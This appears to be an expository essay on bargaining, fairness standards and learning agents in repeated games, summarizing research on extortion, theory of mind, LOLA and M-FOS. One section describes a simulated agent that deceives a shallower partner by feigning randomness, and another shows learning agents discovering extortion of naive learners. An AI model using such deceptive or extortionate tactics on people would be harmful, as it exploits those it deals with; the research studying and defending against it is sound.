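In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a program search for a strategy by trial and error in 20-round games against well-known strategies. Its reward depended on its own payoff and its lead over the opponent. The resulting strategy mostly copies the opponent's last move, but it cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection and forgives a defection in the opening round. In an evolving population that included eight zero-determinant strategies, it displaced all the other strategies and raised the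 average payoff from 2.900 to 2.938. In a population of about 50 without generous tit-for-tat, it raised the average from 1.78 to 2.94.

These games had no mistakes, which probably helped. Under the rules Su and colleagues describe, if one of two cooperating copies defected by accident, they would fall into the same alternating retaliation as two tit-for-tat players. The strategy escapes mutual defection, but it breaks this alternation only at the start of a game, whereas CAPRI recovers from an accidental defection in two rounds.

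*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes simple evolutionary processes that lead to the highest payoff in every social dilemma it covers. Many earlier models produced much cooperation only when the benefit of helping was large compared with what the helper gave up.

### From populations to two negotiators

Extortion fails in a population largely because extortioners meet each other. X does not have this problem if Y is her only opponent. If Y is a naive learner, she can get 3.73 a round by extortion but only 3 by generosity, even though extortioners do badly in tournaments.

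*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, covers a case in between, where the two players come from separate populations. Extortioners on one side never meet each other, and the paper finds that the prospects of extortion improve greatly. A host species, for instance, may be able to extort the microbes that live inside it. Two negotiators with fixed and different roles, such as an employer and a job applicant, are more like players from separate populations than players from the same one.

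Populations also reach equal terms because players copy those who are generous, and the strategies that score badly disappear. Two negotiators, X and Y, have to change their own strategies instead, and they bear the losses until they do. Akin's tests still apply to them because his proof concerns two players and doesn't involve a population. If X adopts a good strategy, Y cannot score higher than it would under full cooperation.

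A player's past opponents can still affect what she expects of the next one. If most of X's opponents were partners who kept offering equal terms and never accepted less, she should doubt that Y will give in to χ = 3. Once she puts that chance below 12%, even the gentler kind of refusal gives her reason to offer equal terms at once.

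## Bargaining when the players disagree about what is fair

So far, equal terms have meant an average of 3 points each, and hardly anyone would define them differently in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The game is symmetric, meaning that if the players can reach a pair of scores, they can also reach it with the scores swapped. Three points each also gives the largest total they can reach. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) observe that in symmetric games every impartial standard of fairness leads to the same result, as long as the players can toss a coin when needed.

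If X's payoffs are doubled and Y's stay the same, mutual cooperation gives X 6 and Y 3, while mutual defection gives X 2 and Y 1. X therefore gains 4 from mutual cooperation and Y gains only 2. Y could ask to defect in every fourth round while X goes on cooperating. X would then average 4.5 and Y 3.5, which is 2.5 more than each gets from mutual defection. X could answer that they are both cooperating fully already and that Y is asking for permission to cheat. Someone who cared only about the total would want X to defect in every round while Y cooperates, since that produces 10 points a round instead of the 9 from mutual cooperation.

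### Ten hours on a shared machine

Suppose X and Y must agree how to divide ten hours on a machine, and both get nothing if the talks fail. An hour is worth 2 points to X and 1 point to Y, so if X gains u1, Y gains u2 = 10 − u1/2.

| Rule | Hours for X and Y | X's gain | Y's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Equal gains | 3.33 and 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
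| Largest total | 10 and 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product of the two players' gains. Here the product is 10u1 − u1²/2, which is highest at u1 = 10. At that point, a small change in the division lowers one player's gain by the same percentage as it raises the other's. For instance, if X gives up 1 of her 10 points, Y gains half a point on top of his 5, so each gain changes by 10%.

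The equal-gains (egalitarian) rule gives both players the same gain over what they would get if the talks failed. The largest-total (utilitarian) rule divides the machine's time to maximize their combined points. It doesn't take into account what each player would get if the talks failed, and here Y has no selfish reason to agree to it. If the points were money, X could use the machine for all ten hours, earn 20 and pay Y 10. X would then do at least as well as under either of the first two rules, and Y would do better. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually can't make such payments.

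The rules also differ in whether they require comparing X's points with Y's. Suppose X measures her gains in units twice as large, so that an hour is worth 1 of the new units. The Nash solution still gives each player five hours. The equal-gains rule now does too, instead of giving X 3.33 hours and Y 6.67. Every division now has the same total, so the largest-total rule no longer favours any of them. These last two rules therefore make sense only if a point to X means the same as a point to Y. Stastny and colleagues note that people who want a rule that ignores units usually argue that nobody can compare two people's satisfaction in this way.

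Another rule that does not depend on units, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get. In this example it gives the same result as the Nash solution, because X gets 10 of a possible 20 and Y gets 5 of a possible 10. But if X had only five hours of work to do, the most she could get would be 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would then give both players 6.67 points, while the Nash solution would still give them 10 and 5. The two rules differ in whether options that neither player would end up choosing affect the division.

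### Two sincere refusals

Suppose X believes in the Nash solution and Y in equal gains, and each refuses to accept less than what they consider a fair share. X counts hours and sees Y demanding twice as many as she would get. Y counts points and sees X demanding twice his gain, as an extortioner with χ = 2 would. Neither gives way, so both get nothing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner and an opponent who insists on equal scores reach the same deadlock.

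Y cannot easily tell whether X is sincere, because an extortioner would also say that her demand was fair and could choose whichever principle favoured her. He would learn more from a case where her principle works against her, though the two players may never face one. Suppose they share a machine where an hour is worth 1 point to X and 2 to Y. Equal hours would give X only 5 points, while equal gains would give her 6.67. If she sincerely believed in equal hours, she would still ask for five hours, whereas an opportunist would switch to asking for equal gains.

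Y may not know what an hour is worth to X. If X claims it is worth only 1 point and Y believes in equal gains, Y will offer her five hours, and she will get her 10 points without arguing about principles. X has the same trouble judging Y. Waiting doesn't quickly reveal whether a player is sincere, since a sincere believer behaves just like the stubborn types that flexible bargainers imitate in a war of attrition.

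### Refusing just often enough

A player who refuses anything below what he considers his fair share loses the whole deal whenever the other player's estimate differs even slightly from his own. If he accepts less, others have a reason to offer him less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed a policy between the two in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Under this policy, a player accepts a bargain he considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under one he considers fair.

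His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 12 points in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If the other agent thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself would be fair, you should refuse, because agreeing would reward it for holding that view. You can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for it, since it would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

A later page, Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, uses chance to create such a bargain. Suppose there are 10 points to divide, Y thinks 5 is fair, and X offers him 4 and keeps 6. If he accepts with probability 5/6, she expects 6 × 5/6 = 5 points, the same as if she had offered 5. He therefore accepts slightly less often, so that she loses a little by offering less. Yudkowsky's formula for the probability of accepting an offer q below 5 is (5/(10 − q)) raised to the power 1.01. Y then accepts an offer of 4 about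 83% of the time, and X expects 4.99 points.

X may sincerely believe that she should get 6, in which case she will keep offering 4 and Y will turn her down about one time in six. On average, X then gets 5 points instead of 6 and Y gets 3.33 instead of 4, so together they lose 1.67 of the 10 points. If Y always refused, they would lose all 10. The average loss grows with the disagreement, to 2.86 points when X offers 3 and 4.44 when she offers 1.

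Against a χ = 3 extortioner in the repeated game, Y can remove her profit from extortion without randomizing. He cooperates just enough to keep her average slightly below the 3 points she would get from equal terms. He then averages about 1.67, only 0.24 less than if he gave in, so he gives up much less than he would by refusing outright.

People reject low offers much more often than Yudkowsky's formula prescribes. The table compares the formula with acceptance rates from an experiment cited on his page.

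| Offer out of 10 | Acceptance under the formula | Acceptance by people | Proposer's expected gain against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 1.80 |

Yudkowsky suggests that the severity may make sense if some responders accept low offers more readily. Suppose Y accepts 70% of offers of 3, so that a proposer who offers him 3 earns 4.90 on average. If more than one responder in fourteen accepts such offers 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell responders apart earns more by offering everyone 3 than by offering everyone 5. Y then has to refuse more often to make up for the others.

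### Conditions and objections

Yudkowsky's original post adds three clarifications. The player must already have a definition of a fair outcome, because the method doesn't supply one. He should also prepare a series of fallback bargains, each less fair to him and worse for the other player than the last, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and must not tailor the series to an opponent in a way that rewards exaggerated claims. Finally, he must take the other player's alternatives into account. For example, selling a customer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price won't deter her if she can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

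The post also assumes that the players can read each other's programs. If they can't, X may never learn why Y sometimes refuses, and if she doesn't expect refusals to depend on her offer, she has no reason to change it. Yudkowsky would have Y apply the policy even to a machine that cannot change its demand, if somebody designed it, because otherwise people would build such machines. But a farmer shouldn't refuse the harvest of a field that gives him an "unfair" amount of grain.

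In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful alternative, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for them. In the machine example, Y thinks that X deserves 6.67 points and X thinks that Y deserves 5. X therefore uses the machine for 3.33 hours and Y for 5, and it stands idle for the remaining 1.67. Under randomized refusal, X would get about 6.67 points and Y about 3.33 if X made the proposal, and each would get about 5 if Y did. Armstrong's division is at least as good for both players in either case.

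Its weakness is that X's idea of fairness affects only Y's gain, so she could lower her estimate of what he deserves, out of spite or as a threat, without losing anything herself. Randomized refusal uses a small penalty to prevent this. Another commenter worked out that if both players choose their penalties as well as they can, the penalties shrink towards zero and the result approaches Armstrong's. How much the players should waste therefore depends on how far they trust each other.

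### The ROSE value

The ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction") is a 2022 definition of a fair division, meant to make threats less profitable. The basic version assumes that the players can pay each other. If X goes first, she chooses a move and pays Y just enough to go along with her plan. Her share is the most she can gain this way, and Y gets the rest of the largest total the two could produce. The ROSE value gives each player the average of this result and the result when Y goes first.

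When the players can't make payments, the calculation uses the rate at which they can exchange one player's gain for the other's. With the machine, that rate is 2 points of X's for 1 of Y's, and the ROSE value gives them 10 and 5, the same as the Nash solution. The two differ once X can threaten Y. Suppose she finds a way to make him lose 5 points if talks fail. The Nash solution measures gains from what the players get if talks fail, so it now gives X 15 and Y 2.5. The ROSE division stays at 10 and 5, because the most X could get from the machine is still 20.

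This protection covers only harm that X could do whatever Y chose. She can still profit by threatening to hurt him only if he chooses something she dislikes, though her profit then depends on what the threat gains her and not on how much it would hurt him. A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE divisions, and the players may disagree about which one to use. They could bargain again over that, with less at stake each time, but nobody has proved that this always works for larger groups. Y may also believe that equal gains are fair, in which case the players would disagree about whether to accept the new definition of fairness.

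### Trained agents with different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning programs run into the same trouble. They used two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. They also used two games with several ways to cooperate. In the first, two players each choose a Bach or Stravinsky concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Bach has the larger total, Stravinsky gives equal shares, and tossing a coin between them gives the highest product of average gains. The second is a version of the coin game in which the coins that add most to the players' combined score benefit one player more than the other.

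Some agents learned with LOLA, an algorithm that takes the opponent's learning into account. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that learns to play the best outcome under a chosen standard and punishes an opponent who departs from it. The researchers gave these agents one of two standards, the largest total payoff or the largest total after a penalty for inequality. They trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs, as might happen if two companies deployed negotiating programs without consulting each other.

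In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained in different pairs typically cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than pairs trained together if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if they didn't. On a scale where 0 is a breakdown and 1 is the best result by either standard, two agents that maximized the total scored 0.82 in the unequal coin game, while one pairing of such an agent with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12. The LOLA agents had no explicit standard, but in the concert game different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet.

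The tit-for-tat agents also failed to tell disagreement from cheating. In the unequal coin game, they punished some of their opponent's moves as defections, although the opponent was following an impartial standard.

To prevent breakdowns, the researchers gave an agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If the opponent seems to be following another standard in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the concert game, this worked whenever the two agents' sets shared a standard. In the unequal coin game, the total-maximizing agent's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when its partner would accept either standard.

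A flexible agent that accepts either standard always ends up with the one its inflexible opponent prefers. Stastny and colleagues proved that some such disadvantage is unavoidable. If each player uses a strategy from an equilibrium that is best by their own standard, neither player can get more than the smaller of the amounts that the two standards would give that player. For X and Y with their machine, these limits are 6.67 and 5, the same as Armstrong's division. For the players to do better, at least one must use a strategy that others could exploit.

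The experiments made agreement easier than it would be in practice. Each agent knew the other's payoffs, and the researchers supplied a short list of fairness standards and wrote the rule for switching between them.

### Adapting to another player's standard

In more recent simulations, agents have learned to accommodate a standard of fairness they don't share. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes an ultimatum game in which the proposer cares only about its own payoff, while the responder also gets a reward for fairness. The two settled on low offers when this reward had little weight, and moved to fair ones as its weight increased. A selfish proposer can thus learn to meet a responder's standard just by finding out which offers are accepted. A responder would presumably gain from exaggerating its standard to such a proposer.

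*Fairness over Equality* (2026) deals with agents that dislike unequal rewards. In an asymmetric game, such an agent may defect to close a gap caused by the players' roles rather than their behaviour. The paper instead compares each agent's reward with its own possible range. In the prisoner's dilemma with X's payoffs doubled, mutual cooperation puts both players at 60% of their range, so they count as equally cooperative. This prevents needless retaliation, but it also settles the dispute in X's favour, and a Y who believes in equal gains would still object.

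Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"* why capable agents might choose not to adapt. In one example, Bob can inspect Alice's bargaining program before choosing his own. As in a commitment race, he may prefer not to look, because looking suggests that he will go along with her demands and gives her reason to make her program demand more. He has the same problem if his program lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, because her program can demand more from programs that do this.

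A renegotiation program avoids this problem. Bob's program departs from its original demand only if Alice's program would have made the same demand of a version of his program that never adapted. If she asks for more because Bob is flexible, she loses the benefit of his flexibility. But this works only if Alice and Bob can check each other's programs, which two people arguing over a machine can't do.

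Yudkowsky hopes that a shared idea of fairness will give agents a natural point of agreement. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but sees no strong reason to expect them to agree on fair demands. Even if they share a theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or consider different evidence about each other. An agent's past behaviour is also a poor guide when the stakes are much higher than before. So each may have to commit to a demand while unsure what the other considers fair.

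## How many levels of modelling the other player are useful

A player who must choose a demand without knowing what her opponent will accept can try to work out how he thinks. He may be doing the same with her, and she can allow for that too. Researchers number these steps as orders of theory of mind. A player at order zero predicts her opponent only from his past behaviour. At order one, she considers what he wants and how he will respond to her. At order two, she also considers how he models her.

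### One offer at three orders

Suppose X and Y play an ultimatum game over 10 points in every round. X has always offered Y 3 points, and Y has always accepted. X offers 3 again, with ten rounds left including this one.

At order zero, Y expects 3 points in every round because X has never offered anything else. Y has no reason to refuse, so he accepts each time and collects 30 points.

At order one, he considers that X wants points too, and that she loses 7 when he rejects. He expects that if he rejects, she will learn that 3 is not enough and offer 5 from then on. He would give up 3 points now and collect 45 over the other nine rounds, so he rejects.

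Suppose X then offers 3 again. If Y is an order-one player, he may conclude that she doesn't respond to rejections, and accept. If he is an order-two player, he considers how X expects him to interpret her offer. If she takes him for an order-zero player, who learns what to expect from her past offers, she has a reason to repeat 3 even if she would rather give him 5 than get nothing. Her second offer is therefore only weak evidence that she will never raise it, and he can reject it too. He gains overall if she switches to 5 after at most three rejections.

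Press and Dyson's player with a theory of mind needs only order one. Their naive learner is at order zero.

### Level-k models, cognitive hierarchies and interactive POMDPs

Economists describe nested reasoning with level-k models. A level-0 player acts without considering the others, perhaps at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Suppose many people each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names 25 and a level-2 player names 12.5.

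In a cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 37.5, and names 18.75.

Both models fix in advance what a player assumes about the others. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) point out in *Negotiating with other minds* that this can hurt him in a repeated game, because he doesn't use his opponent's moves to learn how she actually reasons.

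The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, lets a player learn this during the game. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning when the planner cannot see the full state of the world. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected long-run result. In the interactive version, the unknown state includes the opponent's type, meaning her preferences and beliefs.

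Y begins with a list of types that X might be. After each of X's moves, he raises the probability of the types that were likely to make it. For each reply he could give, he simulates how every type would respond and how her beliefs about him would change. He weights the results by his current probabilities and picks the best reply. The types on his list may have their own lists of types that Y might be. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes how this nesting ends with a type that reacts without modelling anyone.

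Each extra order multiplies the computation. Suppose X can make 11 different offers and plans two rounds ahead. She has to predict Y's answer at 253 points, 11 in the first round and 242 in the second. If Y also plans two rounds ahead, X needs a search of about the same size to predict each answer, for a total of around 64,000 predictions. Another order raises the total to around 16 million. If the players also consider three types at each order, they have to keep track of 3 chains of models, then 9, then 27. Programs usually reduce the computation by sampling some of the possible futures, as Alon and colleagues' deeper player does.

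### What each further order adds

Order zero can work well when the prediction is accurate. Glynatsi and Knight searched for the best memory-one strategy against each of 1,000 random pairs of known opponents, and measured how far each best response was from the nearest extortionate strategy. This distance, the squared error that Knight and colleagues use to recognise extortion, averaged 0.34, with a median of 0.17. It exceeded 1.05 in 5% of cases, compared with 1.24 for a player who always cooperates. So the best response to known opponents sometimes resembles extortion, but often doesn't.

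Glynatsi and Knight also let a player recalculate its best response as the make-up of an evolving population changed. This raised its chance of taking over the population by 4.4% on average, and by 25% in some cases. The opponents kept the same four probabilities throughout, so these figures measure the benefit of accurate prediction, not any gain from persuading an opponent to change.

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) directly compares orders of theory of mind in simulated repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players, X and Y, have mostly played paper. At order zero, Y expects paper again and plays scissors. At order one, he realises that X expects paper from him and will play scissors, so he plays rock. At order two, he realises that X expects scissors from him and will play rock, so he plays paper.

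Each match lasted 20 games, and the researchers averaged the scores over 500 matches. They varied each player's learning speed, which sets how much weight the player gives to the latest move compared with earlier ones.

| Player's order | Opponent's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1, and wins almost every game when both learn fast |
| 2 | 1 | Wins clearly, though by slightly less |
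| 3 | 2 | Wins narrowly, and loses on average if it learns fast and its opponent slowly |
| 4 | 3 | No advantage; the faster learner wins |

In a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, where exactly one other move beats each, order-three players again won narrowly and order four again added nothing. The original game has only three moves to predict, which might have hidden the value of deeper reasoning there. In another five-move version, two moves beat each move, which makes an opponent's reasoning harder to infer from her play, and modelling her helped less.

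In all these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player who chooses at random cannot lose on average. The player who models more levels therefore wins only because the opponent's play has a pattern. In negotiation, by contrast, both players can gain if they find the right deal.

De Weerd and colleagues' 2015 study used Colored Trails, a board game for research on negotiation. Each player has four coloured chips and a goal on the board, and hands in a chip of the matching colour to enter a tile. A step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and an unused chip is worth 50. Suppose X's goal is three steps away and she lacks only the black chip for the last step. She can take two steps and keep two chips, for 300 points. If she swaps a spare chip for a black one, she scores 850. The same swap may help the other player, Y, just as much, but neither player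 knows the other's goal at the start. They take turns making offers until they agree or one of them withdraws.

Order one helped only a little in this game, while order two helped a great deal. De Weerd and colleagues explain that a player at order two can reason about how to communicate her interests through her offers. If X asks for a black chip and offers a white one, Y learns something about which path she wants to take and can look for a trade that suits them both. In their earlier experiments with single offers, orders one and two both increased a player's share, but higher orders didn't help further.

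People also reasoned at order two in Colored Trails, without prompting, when their computer partner did. This is deeper than usual for one-shot games, where Camerer and colleagues estimated an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning. A player in a long negotiation can also learn a lot just by watching what the other does. De Weerd and colleagues cite Pynadath and colleagues' simulation of simpler bargaining, in which a theory of mind was only marginally useful.

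The best depth can also depend on how many other players reason deeply. In simulations by Devaine and colleagues, which the 2015 paper summarises, only the deepest reasoners survived in a competitive game of hide-and-seek. In a game where two players had to coordinate, the population settled at two thirds order-two and one third order-one players.

### Deception in a repeated ultimatum game

A player who chooses her offers based on what her partner will infer from them can also mislead him. Alon and colleagues simulated this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, the sender divides a sum, say 10 points, and can offer any whole number of points.

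The receiver, Y, considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two, called threshold senders, care about their own share. One sees no benefit in keeping less than 1 point, and the other sees none in keeping less than 5. Both start with low offers and raise them after rejections, until Y accepts or they reach their limit. Y therefore rejects a threshold sender's early offers to get higher ones, but accepts anything from a random sender, since rejections don't affect her later offers. Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1, but in the terms used above, Y is at order one.

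The deceptive sender, X, is at order two and can simulate what Y will conclude from her offers. She pretends to be random by opening with a high offer. Suppose Y initially thinks each type is equally likely and that threshold senders choose as randomly as he does. A random sender opens with 5 once in 11 games, and a threshold sender about once in 235. An opening offer of 5 therefore raises Y's probability that X is random from 33% to 91%.

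X then lowers her offers sharply. Y keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce one 5 followed by eleven 1s as any other particular sequence. A threshold sender would have repeated the offer that Y accepted, so the drop makes X look even less like one. Y updates his probabilities correctly, but X's true type is not among those he considers. On average, X kept 40% more than Y expected if her own threshold was 1 point, and 70% more if it was 5.

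Y could look for deception by adding X's type to his list, but he would then need to model someone who already models him. Alon and colleagues explain that a player in such a hierarchy cannot correctly infer the intentions of anyone who models at a deeper level than he does. A complete model of X would contain a complete model of Y, including the model of X that Y was trying to build.

### An alarm for the shallower player

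Y can still notice that something is wrong without knowing what X is doing. Alon and colleagues gave him two checks, both of which compare the real game with many games he simulates against each type on his list. The first compares the pattern of offers. For senders whose moves depend on what has happened so far, he does this with a file-compression program, because a sequence that repeats the same offer compresses more than a varied one. The second is whether his total income falls within the range he would expect from that type.

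If a type fails either check, Y rules it out for the rest of the game. Once he has ruled out every type, he rejects all further offers, so neither player earns anything more. X can simulate the checks and knows exactly when they would lead him to do this, but to avoid it she has to vary her offers and pay him more. With one choice of settings, the ratio of her total income to his fell by more than 40%.

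The alarm can reduce Y's income, and no single setting was best against every sender. Strict settings often made Y mistake a genuinely random sender for a deceiver, and he then turned down all her remaining offers. Against the deceptive sender with the low threshold, some settings cut his income by more than half compared with no alarm. The sender with the high threshold made acceptable offers only when the settings were loose. The alarm can also go off because Y started with the wrong probabilities, or because X is more generous than he expected. Alon and colleagues suggest a similar alarm for people dealing with language models, but they did not test one.

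### Assuming the wrong depth

Modelling at a higher level than the opponent can matter more than the number of levels a player uses. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) simulates a repeated trust game in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. The two players are always one level apart. When the investor models at the higher level, she sees through the trustee's deception and invests less. When the trustee does, he exploits her. Behaviour hardly changes from level 4 upwards.

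A player can also overestimate how deeply the other player reasons. Suppose X is a fixed program that always offers 3. An order-two Y may mistake the repeated offers for a bluff, and he loses 3 points each time he rejects one. With ten rounds left, five rejections reduce his total from 30 points to 15, while an order-zero player gets all 30.

The simulated players in de Weerd and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors study avoid some of these mistakes by making a separate prediction for each order and checking which ones come true. With a learning speed of 0.6, a player with 0.9 confidence in order one moves to 0.96 after a correct prediction or 0.36 after a wrong one. Three wrong predictions in a row lower it from 0.9 to below 0.06. Confidence in a higher order rises only when its prediction is right and those of the lower orders are wrong, so the player is less likely to overestimate the opponent.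 The method helps the player reason less deeply when he should, but gives him no model of an opponent who reasons more deeply than he can.

Modelling a deeper opponent can leave a player worse off than ignoring her reasoning. Pretending to be random works for X only because Y draws conclusions from her offers. If she opens with 5 and then offers 1 in each of the other eleven rounds, he collects 16 points. If he instead rejects every offer below 4, whatever he believes about her, the pretence no longer helps X. Her best reply is then to offer 4 every time, which gives him 48 points.

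Y loses little by following this rule against a sender who really is random. He turns down offers of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and his average falls from 5 points a round to about 4.5. He loses more against an ordinary threshold sender who is content to keep 1 point, because the rule makes him accept her first offer of 4 or more, and he could have got her to offer much more by modelling her.

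## Learning agents that shape how their opponents learn

Littman and Stone wrote the strategies Bully and Godfather by hand to steer programs that learn. Later researchers trained programs to find such strategies. A player shapes her opponent when she chooses her play for its effect on what he learns, and a program trained to do this is called a learning-aware agent. When both players are learning-aware, each may try to extort the other, which could end in a standoff or on equal terms.

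### Two naive learners drift into defection

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, first trained two programs that did not try to shape each other's learning. Each had a memory-one strategy plus a chance of cooperating in the opening round, making five probabilities, which started at random values. At every training step, each program changed its probabilities slightly in the direction that would most raise its own score if the other's strategy stayed the same. The payoffs were 0 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector, so cooperating always lowered a player's own score by 1 and raised the opponent's by 2. Over 50 runs the programs averaged −1.98, almost exactly the score for permanent mutual defection.

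A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose Y looks only at X's last move, and cooperates with probability a if X cooperated and b if X defected. By cooperating instead of defecting, X loses 1 point now but raises Y's chance of cooperating in the next round by a − b, which is worth 2(a − b) points to her. She comes out ahead only if a − b is above 1/2. If a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens one time in eight. X and Y therefore both usually learn to cooperate less.

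Y could change this by rewarding X's cooperation more reliably. But that loses him points at once and helps him only if X learns from it, and a naive learner doesn't consider how his strategy affects X's learning.

### LOLA adds the opponent's next step

Let θX and θY stand for the two players' probabilities, and VX and VY for their expected scores. A naive X changes θX in the direction ∂VX/∂θX, which records how much her score would change with each of her probabilities. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has her raise a different quantity:

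VX(θX, θY + ΔθY), where ΔθY = η ∂VY/∂θY.

This is her score after Y has taken one naive learning step of size η. His step depends on her strategy, so she can change her strategy to alter what he learns. For small steps, she moves her probabilities in the direction

∂VX/∂θX + η (∂VX/∂θY)(∂²VY/∂θX∂θY).

The first term is the naive learner's. The second, the shaping term, multiplies what X gains from a change in Y's strategy by the effect of her own strategy on his incentive to make that change.

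In the simplified game, suppose X now responds to Y, cooperating with probability a after Y cooperated and b after Y defected. Y cooperates with the same probability q in every round. Y's score changes with q at a rate of 2(a − b) − 1. If a, b and q all start at 1/2 and η is 1/4, the formula gives these values.

| X's probability of cooperating | Naive term | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
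| a, after Y cooperated | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| b, after Y defected | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

A naive X would lower both probabilities. With LOLA she raises a and lowers b, which moves her towards tit-for-tat. Once a exceeds b by more than 1/2, Y, who is a naive learner, starts learning to cooperate. If he comes to cooperate in every round while she plays tit-for-tat, the two terms for a become −1 and +0.5, and she begins to take advantage of him by defecting now and then.

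The method requires X to know Y's current probabilities, his payoffs and how large a step he takes when he learns. She also assumes he is a naive learner and looks only one step ahead. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the first requirement in a version where X estimates Y's strategy from his moves.

Two LOLA agents scored −1.06 on average, close to the −1 they would have scored by always cooperating, and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases. Adopting LOLA was also in each player's own interest. In a separate comparison, switching from naive learning to LOLA raised a player's score from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent.

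Foerster and colleagues then tried a larger game, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's strategies.

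### When the opponent is shaping too

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", because each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. This mistake can also stop them from converging. LOLA's shaping term may not be zero even at a pair of strategies where two naive learners would stop changing, so it can push the agents away from that pair.

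One remedy is for X to predict a LOLA step instead of a naive one. Y could then predict that X does this, and the sequence would never end, as with the orders of theory of mind. Foerster and colleagues tried one extra level and found no benefit. Their second-order agent scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than an ordinary LOLA agent scores against the same opponent.

The error does much more damage in the game of chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version where each driver loses 100 points in a crash and scores between −1 and 1 otherwise. After a single update, a LOLA agent usually drives straight, which teaches most learning opponents to swerve. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points, so they must have crashed in about 86% of rounds. They reached the same standoff as two Bullies, although neither was programmed to be stubborn.

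Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, report a milder failure in the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely hunt hares alone. LOLA and two related methods tended to settle on 1 point each when both players could have had 4. Qiao and colleagues instead give each agent an adjustable weight on the other's payoff. This may be a good way to get cooperation, but an agent that cares about its opponent's payoff is no longer purely selfish, so the method addresses a different problem.

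### An opponent's learning as one long game

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, removes the need to predict Y's learning step by treating a long series of games as a single larger game. X plays one game with a fixed strategy, Y learns from it, and X then chooses her strategy for the next. Her score is the total over 100 such games. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program, which tries things and repeats what scores higher, can learn to play this larger game without a model of how Y learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, its input includes both players' current strategies.

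With the same payoffs as before, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 to the naive learner's −1.52. Against M-FOS, the naive learner did worse than if it had always defected, which could never happen against a fixed extortionate strategy. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extortion and defection. The naive learner's learning steps were too small to keep up with these switches.

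Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and work out the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and its strategies were now close to zero-determinant extortion. Lu and colleagues had not given it Press and Dyson's formula, and they believe it was the first learning algorithm to discover extortion.

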